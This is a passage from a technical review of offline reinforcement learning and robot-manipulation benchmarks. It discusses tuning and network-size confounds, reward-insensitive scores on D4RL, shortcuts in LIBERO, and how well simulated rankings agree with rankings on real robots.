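JumpStart's results also have limits. The study includes no Robomimic data, and only seven datasets from people alongside 32 continuous datasets from trained agents. Its "full set" is just a larger selection of tasks, and a different selection might put another method first. Tuning each algorithm on each dataset took 200 policies with 100 rollouts each, or 20,000 rollouts in total, so the scores reflect what a method can do with almost unlimited access to the simulator. Each score averages the best quarter of the trials, so it depends partly on how widely Omi and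 colleagues set the tuning ranges.

JumpStart's numbers are no safer to copy than any others. On Minari's antmaze-large-play dataset, BC scored 20.0 in tests by Younis and colleagues and the equivalent of 0.7 in JumpStart. Younis and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint and used a different scale, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

### Network size and other details

A new method usually comes with new code, which may differ from the baseline's in ways unrelated to the method's main idea. ReBRAC deliberately changes such details while keeping the principle of TD3+BC. It uses a deeper critic, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), a discount closer to 1, and separate penalties for the policy and the critic. ReBRAC is one of the two baselines that Jackson and colleagues recommend in the Clean Slate study.

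In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang and colleagues (2023) varied 20 implementation details in three algorithms, CQL, IQL and CRR. According to Omi and colleagues, many of the reported gains came from these details rather than from the algorithms' central ideas, and the effects depended strongly on the data. Omi and colleagues also say that some of Kang and colleagues' recommendations didn't hold across JumpStart's wider range of datasets, so no fixed list of details works for every dataset.

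The clearest demonstration concerns network size and comes from *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested AWAC, an algorithm that clones recorded actions but gives more weight to those to which the critic assigns high value. AWAC could train a simulated humanoid to stand from any one of three datasets, recorded from an agent learning to stand, to walk or to run, yet it failed almost completely when the three were combined.

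Cetin and colleagues tested several explanations, including excessive caution and inaccurate critics, in more than 50,000 experiments. The size of the policy network mattered most. On their mixed datasets, larger networks and five critics instead of two raised AWAC's average score from 69.1 to 91.8 and TD3+BC's from 69.1 to 93.3. A plausible reason is that a small network has to use much of its capacity for running and walking, which don't help with standing.

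They then tried large networks on D4RL. The table lists their averages next to those Kostrikov and colleagues published for the same three algorithms.

| Algorithm | Locomotion, 2021 | Locomotion, large networks | AntMaze, 2021 | AntMaze, large networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 50.1 | 90.3 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 90.6 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 90.1 | 63.0 | 77.2 |

In 2021, IQL appeared to be 27 points better than AWAC on locomotion. With large networks, the two are within a point of each other. On AntMaze, IQL's lead over AWAC has shrunk from 45 points to about six.

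The large networks also have a more modern design and an ensemble of five critics, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. Cetin and colleagues also report that AWAC and IQL surpass the best earlier methods on D4RL, but those methods' scores come from smaller networks. The same objection applies to their own comparison, because larger networks might have improved the earlier methods too.

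### What to check in a results table

The most efficient order is to look for problems that make a comparison meaningless, then ask whether the difference is large enough to matter.

1. **Which numbers did the authors produce themselves?** If the table doesn't mark them, the text or appendix may. A gain over a copied number is a reason to look up the original.
2. **Do the rows describe the same test?** The dataset version, the policy's inputs, the scale of the score and the time limit should all match.
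3. **Which checkpoint does each score come from?** The best of 40 checkpoints against another method's last one is not a fair comparison.
4. **How much tuning did each method get?** Look for the number of settings tried, and whether the authors chose them separately for every dataset. JumpStart suggests at least 25 trials for a baseline on continuous tasks.
5. **Are the networks of similar size?** If the new method has a larger network or more critics, the authors should also show the old method with the same ones.
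6. **What does the "±" measure?** Find the number of training runs first and the number of rollouts second. With three runs of 50 rollouts, a gap of five points on one task is weak evidence.
7. **Why these tasks?** Results for each dataset are more informative than an average, especially if a standard part of the benchmark is missing or one task supplies most of the gain.

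## What the tasks leave untested, and the suites built to test it

Even a fair comparison isn't very useful if all methods score nearly the same, or if a method can score highly without the ability the task was meant to test. Both problems affect parts of D4RL and Robomimic, and researchers have built newer suites in response.

### Which tasks still separate methods

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are too close to the ceiling to distinguish between methods. Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024) wrote in *D5RL* that D4RL was becoming saturated. Recent results support this for only some tasks.

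| Task | Recent result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | Average of 89.1 for DQL (2026) | Nine datasets, 500 rollouts per task |
| AntMaze | At least 83.4 on each of six datasets for ReBRAC-v2 (2026) | Original D4RL recordings |
| Adroit, ball task | 0.3, the best of nine methods (2026) | 25 human demonstrations |
| Robomimic Lift, Can and Square | 100, 96 and 85 for RoMAN-Flow (2026) | Multi-human data, camera images, 400 rollouts per task |

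D4RL scores can exceed 100, so an average of 89.1 on locomotion doesn't show how much room is left for improvement. A better sign of saturation is how close the methods' scores are. When Cetin and colleagues gave AWAC, TD3+BC and IQL large networks, all three averaged between 90.1 and 90.6. Scores on some individual datasets are still improving. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports new best scores on seven of 33 datasets for its method, NEUBAY, although NEUBAY only matches the leading methods overall.

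AntMaze is more informative, since the same three large-network algorithms had scores ranging from 56.4 to 77.2 there. In Adroit, the pen task is the most useful for comparing methods because scores on the other tasks are often zero or perfect.

In Robomimic, Lift and Can are essentially solved with the full datasets, while Square still leaves some room for improvement. BC-RNN's image-based scores of 72.0 on Transport and 67.3 on Tool Hang left more room, but they date from 2021, before Diffusion Policy, and are a poor guide to how hard those tasks are now. Researchers can make a nearly solved task informative again by supplying less data. With only 40 demonstrations per task, Ren and colleagues' methods still scored well below the maximum on Square and Transport.

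### Good scores from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether methods need the reward to score well on D4RL. They took the 15 locomotion datasets and replaced the reward on every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. They trained five methods on each version and evaluated the resulting policies using the true reward.

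The policies were often much better than the recorded behaviour, and in a few cases better than policies trained on the correct reward. The table shows how many steps Hopper and Walker2d lasted before falling, out of a possible 1,000. ATAC is an offline RL method that trains its critic to give the policy the lowest value still consistent with the data.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, negated reward | CQL, true reward | CQL, zero reward |
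|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 22 | 79 | 714 | 959 | 48 | 42 |
| hopper-medium | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 998 | 851 | 595 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 197 | 1,000 | 905 | 910 | 802 | 25 |
| walker2d-medium | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 991 | 105 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 276 | 923 | 968 | 817 | 945 | 71 |

On the random Hopper data, ATAC kept the robot upright about 12 times as long with the negated reward as with the true one.

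In Hopper, the robot's reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about 1,000, or 31 on D4RL's scale. But in the hopper-medium data, the robot mostly stays upright by hopping forward, so a policy that survives by staying close to the recorded behavior also moves forward.

Pessimism is half of the reason it works. Suppose the data contain two actions in some state. One keeps the robot hopping indefinitely, while the other tips it over, and the recording stops. A pessimistic method assigns a low value, say −100, to anything outside the data. With zero rewards and a discount of 0.9, hopping on is worth 0 and tipping over is worth 0.9 × (−100) = −90. If every step instead gives a reward of −1, hopping forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 and tipping over is worth −1 − 90 = −91. The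 policy hops in both cases. An agent that learned online from the same negated reward would do best to fall immediately, since falling ends the negative rewards.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. A sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le 0$$

where $V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted sum of the (possibly wrong) recorded rewards. $V_c^{\pi}$ is the same sum for a cost $c$, which is 1 for any pair of state and action absent from the data and 0 otherwise. The constraint means that the policy must stay within the recorded behaviour for good. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. Cloning doesn't have it, because a cloned action may be in the data and still lead to a fall ten steps later.

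The data also help explain why policies trained on wrong rewards can still score well. Episodes of Hopper and Walker2d end when the robot falls, so longer recordings usually score higher. In hopper-medium, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour or cloning. The medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d contain many different ways to stay up, and wrong rewards generally led to lower scores than true ones. With expert data, staying within the recordings means acting like the expert, and all five methods reached expert level on Walker2d and HalfCheetah whatever the reward.

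Besides changing the reward, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of every fall from the wrong-reward datasets, because a method could otherwise treat the fallen robot as a recorded state in which it is safe to remain. To check the effect of the deletion, they trained on true rewards with the same steps deleted. ATAC's results barely suffered, but CQL's walker lasted only 130 steps on the medium data, down from 991. With zero rewards it lasted 105, so most of CQL's collapse on that dataset seems to come from the deletion.

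Li and colleagues also used the true reward for tuning. For four of the methods, they tried up to four settings per dataset and reward, and kept the one with the best true score over two seeds. They then trained ten new seeds with that setting, which guards against reporting a lucky tuning score. PSPI on hopper-medium-expert with random rewards, for example, dropped from 101.1 in tuning to 58.8 in the final runs. Someone without a simulator could not have chosen settings this way, so the experiment is clearer evidence that training without a correct reward can produce good policies than it is a guide to finding them.

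Their practical suggestion is to train each method on wrong rewards as well and report both scores. They measure a dataset's bias as

$$\frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest of the three returns with wrong rewards. If these are 100 and 80, the bias is 5. If they are 100 and 20, it is 1.25, and the reward matters a great deal.

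Despite this result, D4RL's locomotion scores are still useful for checking whether a method uses rewards on HalfCheetah and the medium-replay datasets, where correct rewards did help. Avoiding unfamiliar situations is also useful in itself. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets of a safety benchmark and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The policies were comparable to those from specialised safe-RL methods, except on the circle tasks, where they often exceeded the safety limit.

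The choice of when a recording ends can create or remove the bias. In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, every recording normally lasts 500 steps. Li and colleagues ended successful recordings when the goal was reached, and ATAC and PSPI could then generally match or beat behavior cloning without a correct reward. Without this change, successful and failed recordings have the same length, so the data would not have this bias.

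### Cloning only the best recordings

Another way to find out what a score requires is to run behavioral cloning on only the highest-return tenth of the trajectories. This method uses rewards only to rank whole trajectories, so if it scores as well as the offline RL methods, the task requires filtering the data but not stitching together parts of different trajectories.

Kostrikov and colleagues included this baseline in their 2021 comparison. On the nine locomotion datasets, it averaged 74.0, compared with 51.9 for ordinary cloning, 76.9 for IQL and 77.6 for CQL. A simple filter therefore achieved most of the gain that IQL and CQL made over cloning on those datasets. On the medium and large AntMaze datasets, the filter scored at most 9.8, while IQL scored at least 39.6, which supports the view that D4RL tests more than imitation.

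Filtered cloning (JumpStart's BCP is one version) is easy to run as a baseline. A paper that claims its method combines recordings should show that the method beats filtered cloning.

### Where offline RL loses performance

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) separates three possible causes of poor performance in offline RL: inaccurate value estimates, which researchers usually blame; failure to turn those values into a good policy; and poor generalization to states the policy encounters only at test time.

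The second step, called policy extraction, often mattered more than the choice of value-learning objective. IQL clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values, whereas TD3+BC maximises value with a cloning penalty. For example, if the recorded actions in some state are 0.2 and 0.4, a policy that minimises weighted squared error has to output an action between them, however they are weighted. If the critic's estimates keep rising up to 0.5, TD3+BC can go past 0.4, though its penalty limits how far. The study found that switching from weighted cloning to an approach like TD3+BC's often improved performance substantially, and concluded that weighted cloning doesn't make full use of the learned values.

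The third cause was also often a big barrier. Policies could choose good actions in states like those in the data and still fail in the unfamiliar states they reached during a rollout. Training on data that covered a wide range of states helped, even if the recorded behaviour was poor, and so did adjusting the policy at test time.

This is consistent with Li and colleagues' warning that varied data can hurt when rewards are wrong or missing, because variety then gives a policy more bad ways to survive. In their theory, too, wider coverage improves the best policy a method can learn when the rewards are correct. A low score in a results table isn't proof of a bad critic, since two methods with equally good critics can score very differently.

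### Random outcomes and poor data

In D4RL's mazes and locomotion tasks, the same action in the same state always has the same result. Real systems are less predictable, and that unpredictability affects some methods more than others.

A benchmark without randomness makes methods that judge a decision by how well a single recording turned out look better than they are. Suppose half of the recordings choose action A, which always earns 5, and the other half choose B, which earns 10 a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. The best tenth of the recordings are then all ones where B earned 10, and cloning them produces a policy that chooses B. A critic averages over the outcomes and correctly rates A higher. Decision Transformer can make the same mistake as cloning when conditioned on a return of 10.

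*NeoRL* (2022) and its successor *NeoRL-2* (2025) are closer to industrial use. NeoRL's domains include locomotion, energy management, stock trading and industrial control. Its datasets are limited in size and come from cautious policies, because factories wouldn't let an experimental controller explore freely. It also supplies separate data for checking a policy before deployment. On many of its datasets, offline RL struggled to beat the policy that collected the data, run without its random variation. D4RL results tables don't normally include this simple baseline.

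NeoRL-2 has seven tasks with further complications: actions that take effect after a delay, outside influences the policy can't control, safety constraints, and very narrow data from controllers already in use. Current methods often struggled to beat the policy that produced the data.

Pessimism can also be a handicap when the data is poor. The NEUBAY paper illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings contain only the first, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plays it forever, even if the second pays out far more often. NEUBAY trains the policy on many models that all fit the recordings, so the policy learns to try the second machine briefly and then settle on the better one. This loses a little when the second machine is worse and gains a lot when it is better. On the more realistic tasks, NEUBAY did best with low-quality data and with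 medium-quality data that had moderate coverage. A benchmark made up mostly of recordings of competent behavior would miss much of that advantage.

### Changing goals and longer routes

Each Maze2D and AntMaze task always tests the same goal, so a policy can succeed by learning one direction to move in at each location, without learning to navigate in general.

*OGBench* (2024) tests policies that receive a goal as input and have to reach it. It has eight types of environment and 85 datasets, covering mazes, ball-dribbling, robot-arm manipulation and drawing puzzles, and each task has several test goals. Some maze datasets contain only short trips, so the policy must join several to reach a distant goal. In others, teleporters send the robot to a random exit, which tests whether a method can distinguish a good route from a lucky one. The largest mazes can take thousands of steps to cross,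 and one of the robots that has to cross them is a simulated humanoid.

Scores on OGBench still differ clearly between methods, as the results on its two-cube task showed. But *Flow Q-Learning*, like many other offline RL papers, uses versions of the tasks with a fixed goal and an ordinary reward. These versions keep the harder tasks but not the changing goals, so a good score on them is no evidence that one policy can reach many goals.

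### Realistic robots, objects and kitchens

Hopper and HalfCheetah are simple stick figures that don't model any real robot. D5RL instead uses models of three real robots: the four-legged A1 and two arms, the Franka and the cheaper WidowX. Rafailov and colleagues designed its tasks to combine difficulties that D4RL mostly tests separately.

- The A1 has to walk at 0.7 metres per second after training on recordings of an agent that was learning to walk at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. Other tasks include hiking over uneven ground.
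- The Franka works in a kitchen from camera images, and the textures, colours, lighting, camera angles and arrangement of objects vary. Part of the data is 20 hours of new recordings by people with different levels of experience.
- The WidowX has to sort objects, also from images, after training on the output of imperfect scripts. No script necessarily performs the whole sequence, so the policy has to join the stages.

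The offline RL methods did well on walking, which relies on exact joint readings, but none reliably beat simple behavioral cloning on the more complex manipulation tasks. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that RL methods of the time were unsuitable for large-scale, realistic robot problems.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. The offline RL stage that Wang and colleagues added after imitation raised the average success rate in Meta-World from 72.8% to 81.1%. In LIBERO, a popular manipulation suite, it raised success on the long tasks from 85.6% to 92.2% but made almost no difference on the three shorter sets of tasks. Offline RL can now help on image-based manipulation, though cloning is still hard to beat where it already works well.

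In *LIBERO* (2023), a policy receives camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a particular bowl on a plate. Policies are usually tested on four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the object, Goal varies the instruction, and Long has tasks with several stages. The benchmark was originally designed to study how robots keep learning new tasks, but most papers that use it now compare vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that turn images and instructions into actions.

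*RoboCasa365* (2026) is much larger, with 365 household tasks, 2,500 kitchens and more than 600 hours of human demonstrations. It's also much harder than LIBERO. On the 13 tasks that Song and colleagues re-scored in their audit of success checks, the best of four policies succeeded 41.2% of the time under the original checks, and the weakest 29.8%. The best policy's model reached 37.7% when trained on 30% of the data, so more than tripling the data added just 3.5 points on these tasks.

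Speed is a practical requirement that these suites leave untested, because the simulator normally waits while the policy computes. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, note that diffusion policies often need between 5 and 100 passes through the network for one action, compared with one pass for a conventional policy. Wang and colleagues measured a similar difference between two versions of their own method. The original took about 697 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions and succeeded in 92.2% of rollouts on LIBERO-Long. A compressed version was more than eight times faster, at 81.5 milliseconds, and had a similar success rate of 93.0%.

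### Shortcuts and memorisation in LIBERO

High LIBERO scores don't necessarily show that a policy understands instructions or recognises objects. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a small policy that doesn't process language and wasn't trained on other robot data. It combines a pretrained image network with a simple output layer and has about 90 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It receives a learned code for the task number instead of the instruction. The code is enough to identify the task because LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed public list.

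| LIBERO suite | Small policy, best checkpoint | Small policy, last checkpoint | OpenVLA (7 billion parameters) | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0 | 98.2 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| Object | 100.0 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| Goal | 98.8 | 94.8 | 79.2 | 99.5 |
| Long | 92.4 | 88.0 | 53.7 | 98.8 |

The small policy came within a point of the best published score on three of the four suites. Jiang and colleagues trained it separately on each suite and kept the checkpoint that tested best, which makes the scores in the first column optimistic, but the last checkpoints still beat OpenVLA on all four suites. The result shows that a policy can get a high LIBERO score without any language skills, but not that the large models lack them.

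The same small policy scores far below the best published results on some suites. On the 24 tasks of the original RoboCasa, it scored 18.8%, against a best published score of 79.2%. On RoboTwin 2.0, which has two-armed tasks and more varied scenes, it scored about 60% against 96%. The policy lacks something needed for these suites, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

Other researchers kept the policies fixed and changed the scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) alters the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors, including the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Jiang and colleagues made a much smaller change, drawing new starting states for the usual tasks from LIBERO's own generator and running each policy 10,000 times.

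| Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, generalised setting | Above 90% | 0% |
| LIBERO-Plus, modest changes such as camera angle or starting pose | 95% | Below 30% |
| New starting states, Spatial Forcing policy | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| New starting states, SimVLA policy | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| New starting states, π0.5 policy | 97.6% | 97.4% |

The last three rows show that policies haven't just memorised the starting states in LIBERO's official test, since their scores hold for new states of the same kind. The first two rows show how little variation that kind includes. In LIBERO-PRO, policies made the familiar grasping motion even when an irrelevant object had replaced the target, and nonsense instructions didn't change their behaviour. LIBERO-Plus also found that the models largely ignored the instruction. This fits the small policy's success with a task number in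 place of an instruction.

Jiang and colleagues object that many of these changes go beyond anything in the training data, so the drops may reflect weak generalisation rather than overfitting to the benchmark. That distinction matters for understanding why a policy fails, but it makes no difference to someone about to use the policy in another room.

Two other benchmarks do show overfitting in this narrower sense. In CALVIN, a policy must complete chains of five instructed tasks. The training data include blocks in many positions, but the official test always uses the same ones. When Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks within the range seen in training, the X-VLA policy completed an average of 3.14 tasks per chain, down from 4.17, and finished the whole chain in 46% of attempts, down from 71%. Two weaker policies lost less. In SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot set-ups, the official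 block-stacking test always starts with both blocks on the table, although stacked blocks appear in the training data. When the blocks started on top of other blocks, X-VLA's success rate fell from 60% to 31%.

The narrow range of scores near LIBERO's ceiling also makes it hard to tell whether an improvement is statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues worked out which published improvements must be significant, given only the two average scores. On LIBERO, 19.8% of claims to a new best result met this standard, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa. Suppose an older policy succeeded in 480 of a suite's 500 rollouts. By their formulas, a policy with two more successes can't be significantly better at the usual 5% level, whatever the individual results were, and one with ten more must be. For anything in between, the answer depends on the individual results, which papers could publish without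 any extra computation.

### Whether Robomimic and D4RL have the same weaknesses

None of these percentages apply to Robomimic, and some of the tests would make no sense there. Researchers normally train a separate Robomimic policy for each task and give it no language instruction, so a high score on a task such as Square isn't evidence that the policy can follow language instructions.

Tests with changed scenes are more relevant. Robomimic varies where an object starts but uses the same can, nut, rod and camera positions in training and testing. A 100% success rate on Lift shows that a policy can pick up that cube in that scene. Mandlekar and colleagues found that adding a few accurate velocity inputs halved success on Square, which suggests that the policies learn patterns peculiar to the demonstrations. In V-D4RL, new backgrounds and colours reduced one policy's score almost to zero. Both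 findings make a large drop on altered Robomimic scenes likely, but they don't measure its size.

D4RL and Robomimic fix the training data, which protects them from another weakness that Jiang and colleagues found in SimplerEnv. SimplerEnv lets researchers train on any data. They usually use recordings of a real robot, so a high score in the simulator looks like evidence of generalisation. Jiang and colleagues instead recorded 120 scripted demonstrations per task in the simulator itself, almost exactly at the official starting positions, and trained a tiny policy for each task. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 tests, one fewer than X-VLA, a far larger model with broad training. Doing this on D4RL or Robomimic would break the benchmark's basic rule. The protection is weaker for image policies, because many now start from networks trained on outside data.

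### Which suites papers use now

Robot-learning papers have largely moved to LIBERO. By 21 May 2026, Jiang and colleagues had counted 551 papers that reported results on it, including 79 first posted in March. The other suites they found most often in work on general-purpose robot policies were CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0. Robomimic is now often one test among several. For example, Wang and colleagues used it alongside LIBERO and Meta-World, mainly for a direct comparison with one earlier method.

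Offline RL papers still use D4RL, but more often alongside newer benchmarks. Zhang, Sun and Xiong (2026), in *GoldenStart*, tested their method on both OGBench and D4RL, and the NEUBAY paper used both D4RL and NeoRL. This is sensible because D4RL lets researchers compare a new method with six years of earlier work, while the newer suite shows whether the method can do anything that the old tasks no longer test. Robot learning has less of this balance, since LIBERO is both the most popular of the five suites that Jiang and colleagues audited and one of those that failed the most checks.

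## From simulated scores to physical robots

A reader might draw three conclusions about a physical robot from a method's score of 85% on Robomimic's Square task: that the robot will also succeed about 85% of the time, that the method will beat the same competitors there, and that the design choices behind the score, such as adding a wrist camera, will help there too. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. For example, a simulator that halved every policy's real success rate would predict the wrong scores but still rank the policies correctly.

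### Robomimic's trials on a real arm

In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues built physical versions of Lift, Can and Tool Hang for a Franka arm. One operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. The team trained BC-RNN on these recordings and ran the final checkpoint 30 times per task.

| Task | Simulator, camera images, best checkpoint | Physical arm, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100.0 | 96.7 |
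| Can | 98.0 | 73.3 |
| Tool Hang | 67.3 | 3.3 |

The difference between the columns reflects more than the simulator's errors. The real policies learned from separate, real recordings and were not transferred from the simulator. Each simulated score comes from the best of 30 checkpoints, which on Square and Transport scored 13 to 17 points higher than the last checkpoint. Mandlekar and colleagues did no tuning on the arm, so they call the real results a lower bound. With 30 rollouts, the score on Can is uncertain by about 16 points either way.

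Together, these differences could explain most of the gap on Can, but probably not the gap on Tool Hang. The arm succeeded once in 30 attempts on that task, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were above about 17%.

The design lessons carried over better. Success on the physical Can task fell from 73.3% to 26.7% without random image shifts during training, and to 43.3% without the wrist camera. Both changes had also lowered success in simulation, though Mandlekar and colleagues tested them there on Square and Transport. The size of the effect was harder to predict from simulation. Removing the wrist camera lowered success by 7 points on simulated Square, 31 on simulated Transport and 30 on the physical Can task, but with so few physical rollouts the drop on Can could be anywhere from about 6 to 54 points. The training settings also carried over, at least for easy tasks. They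 came entirely from simulated experiments and gave 96.7% success on the physical Lift task without adjustment.

Only BC-RNN ran on the arm, so the trials can't show whether its large lead over BCQ and CQL would hold on real data.

### Offline RL on the TriFinger robot

To find out whether a ranking holds, researchers have to train and test several methods both in simulation and on hardware. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) did this for offline RL in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*. Their robot, the TriFinger, has three arms that surround a cube and handle it like fingers. A bowl-shaped barrier keeps the cube within reach, so the robot can run unattended. In the Push task, the robot has to move the cube to within 2 cm of a target. In the Lift task, it has to hold the cube in the air at a target position and within 22 degrees of a target orientation.

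Gürtler and colleagues trained expert policies online in a fast simulator, where they randomly varied friction and other properties so that the policies would also work on the real robot. They then ran the same policies in a second simulator and on six physical robots, and recorded both. Each simulated dataset therefore has a real counterpart with the same task, behaviour policy and amount of data. Each full dataset contains 16 hours of pushing or 20 hours of lifting.

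They trained BC, CQL, IQL, AWAC and CRR with five seeds each. AWAC and CRR are both forms of behavioural cloning weighted by a critic. Each policy ran where its training data was collected, either in the simulator or on the robots. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, first in simulation and then on the robots. "Weak and expert" adds an equal amount of data from a weaker, noisier policy to the half-expert data, and "mixed" contains data from many stages of the expert's training.

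| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | BC | CRR | AWAC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, expert | 95 → 92 | 83 → 74 | 94 → 87 | 92 → 80 | 3 → 54 | 88 → 75 |
| Push, mixed | 76 → 49 | 53 → 29 | 9 → 30 | 84 → 61 | 2 → 2 | 69 → 66 |
| Lift, expert | 87 → 66 | 80 → 28 | 84 → 54 | 84 → 31 | 1 → 0 | 80 → 48 |
| Lift, half-expert | 88 → 68 | 67 → 25 | 75 → 37 | 82 → 36 | 0 → 1 | 75 → 30 |
| Lift, weak and expert | 50 → 40 | 47 → 9 | 69 → 29 | 54 → 12 | 0 → 0 | 64 → 15 |
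| Lift, mixed | 68 → 42 | 1 → 0 | 20 → 18 | 32 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 |

On Lift, the learned policies scored lower on the real robots than in simulation. Part of the drop comes from the data, since the expert also succeeded less often there. But the policies fell further behind the expert too. With expert data, CRR came within 3 points of the recorded behaviour in simulation but was 12 points short of it on the robots.

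The simulated ranking only partly held on the robots. CQL failed at lifting in both settings, and CRR was strong in both. But AWAC tied with CRR on the simulated expert data and trailed it by 23 points on the real expert data. AWAC led or tied on three of the four lifting datasets in simulation, while CRR led on all four on the robots. The benefit of a critic also looked smaller in simulation. CRR beat BC on the expert data by 4 points in simulation and by 26 on the robots, so someone with only the simulated results might have chosen BC.

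Adding the weaker policy's recordings to the half-expert lifting data lowered the success rate of all four methods that worked at all, both in simulation and on the robots. Gains from tuning hyperparameters carried over less reliably. The lifting results in the table use hyperparameters that Gürtler and colleagues chose on one simulated dataset. Compared with the default settings, these raised BC's score on the expert data from 64 to 80 in simulation but only from 27 to 28 on the robots. IQL's score rose from 47 to 80 in simulation and from 29 to 48 on the robots.

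Success in these experiments means the cube is in the right pose at the end of the episode. In the real expert lifting data, the cube reached that pose at some point in 87% of episodes, but was still there at the end in 66%. Robomimic ends a rollout at the first success, so under its rule the same recorded behaviour would score 87%.

This is direct evidence about offline RL rankings, but it comes from one kind of robot, two tasks with a cube, and recordings of trained agents. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023) describes a later competition in which participants also had to learn dexterous manipulation from offline data on real hardware.

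### How researchers measure agreement

Most later studies take a set of trained policies, run each one in a simulator and on a robot, and use one of three metrics to summarise how closely the results agree.

- **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line.
- **Spearman correlation** does the same with ranks instead of scores, so it is 1 whenever the two orders are identical.
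- **Mean maximum rank violation** (MMRV) measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. It is 0 if the simulator never reverses a pair.

For $N$ policies with real success rates $R_1, \dots, R_N$, the last measure is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i-R_j|\; v_{ij}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise.

Suppose policies A, B and C succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time on the robot, and 40%, 30% and 35% in the simulator. The Pearson correlation is 0.65 and the Spearman correlation is 0.5. The simulator ranks B and C in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.1, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.067. If C's real rate were 59%, the wrong order would hardly matter, and the MMRV would fall to 0.007, but the Spearman correlation would still be 0.5.

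If the simulated rates had been 40%, 30% and 25%, all three measures would be perfect even though each simulated rate would be half the real one. A high correlation is therefore not evidence that a robot will reach the simulated score.

### Simulators that copy a real scene

SIMPLER, the 2024 project behind the SimplerEnv tasks, was an early attempt to build a simulator that could substitute for testing robot policies on hardware. It identified the main obstacles as differences between simulation and reality in appearance and in how the arm responds to commands, and built simulated versions of real set-ups to reduce them. SIMPLER also introduced the MMRV measure.

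*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. It ran five large pretrained policies in the simulators and on a physical arm, on nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each simulator's ranking and the ranking on the physical arm.

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording of the instruction | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
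|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not available | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real-robot tests when the instructions changed, but did no better than chance when the appearance changed. A high correlation under one condition therefore doesn't show that a simulator will rank policies well under others. The real-robot ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had only 45 real rollouts per kind of change. With five policies, a random order would reach a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. The low figures for SIMPLER don't contradict its results on the scenes it was built to copy, because some of the tasks here were new.

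The same study found that adapting the policies to the simulator with a little fine-tuning on simulated demonstrations raised the average rank correlation in REALM from 0.70 to 0.875. Too much fine-tuning can lower the correlation, because the policies may learn fixed movements that hide how well they generalise.

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, but the policies it tested were trained only on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real Franka arms. The policies' simulated success rates ranked them in the same order as their ratings from RoboArena, which tests policies on physical robots (Spearman correlation of 1.00).

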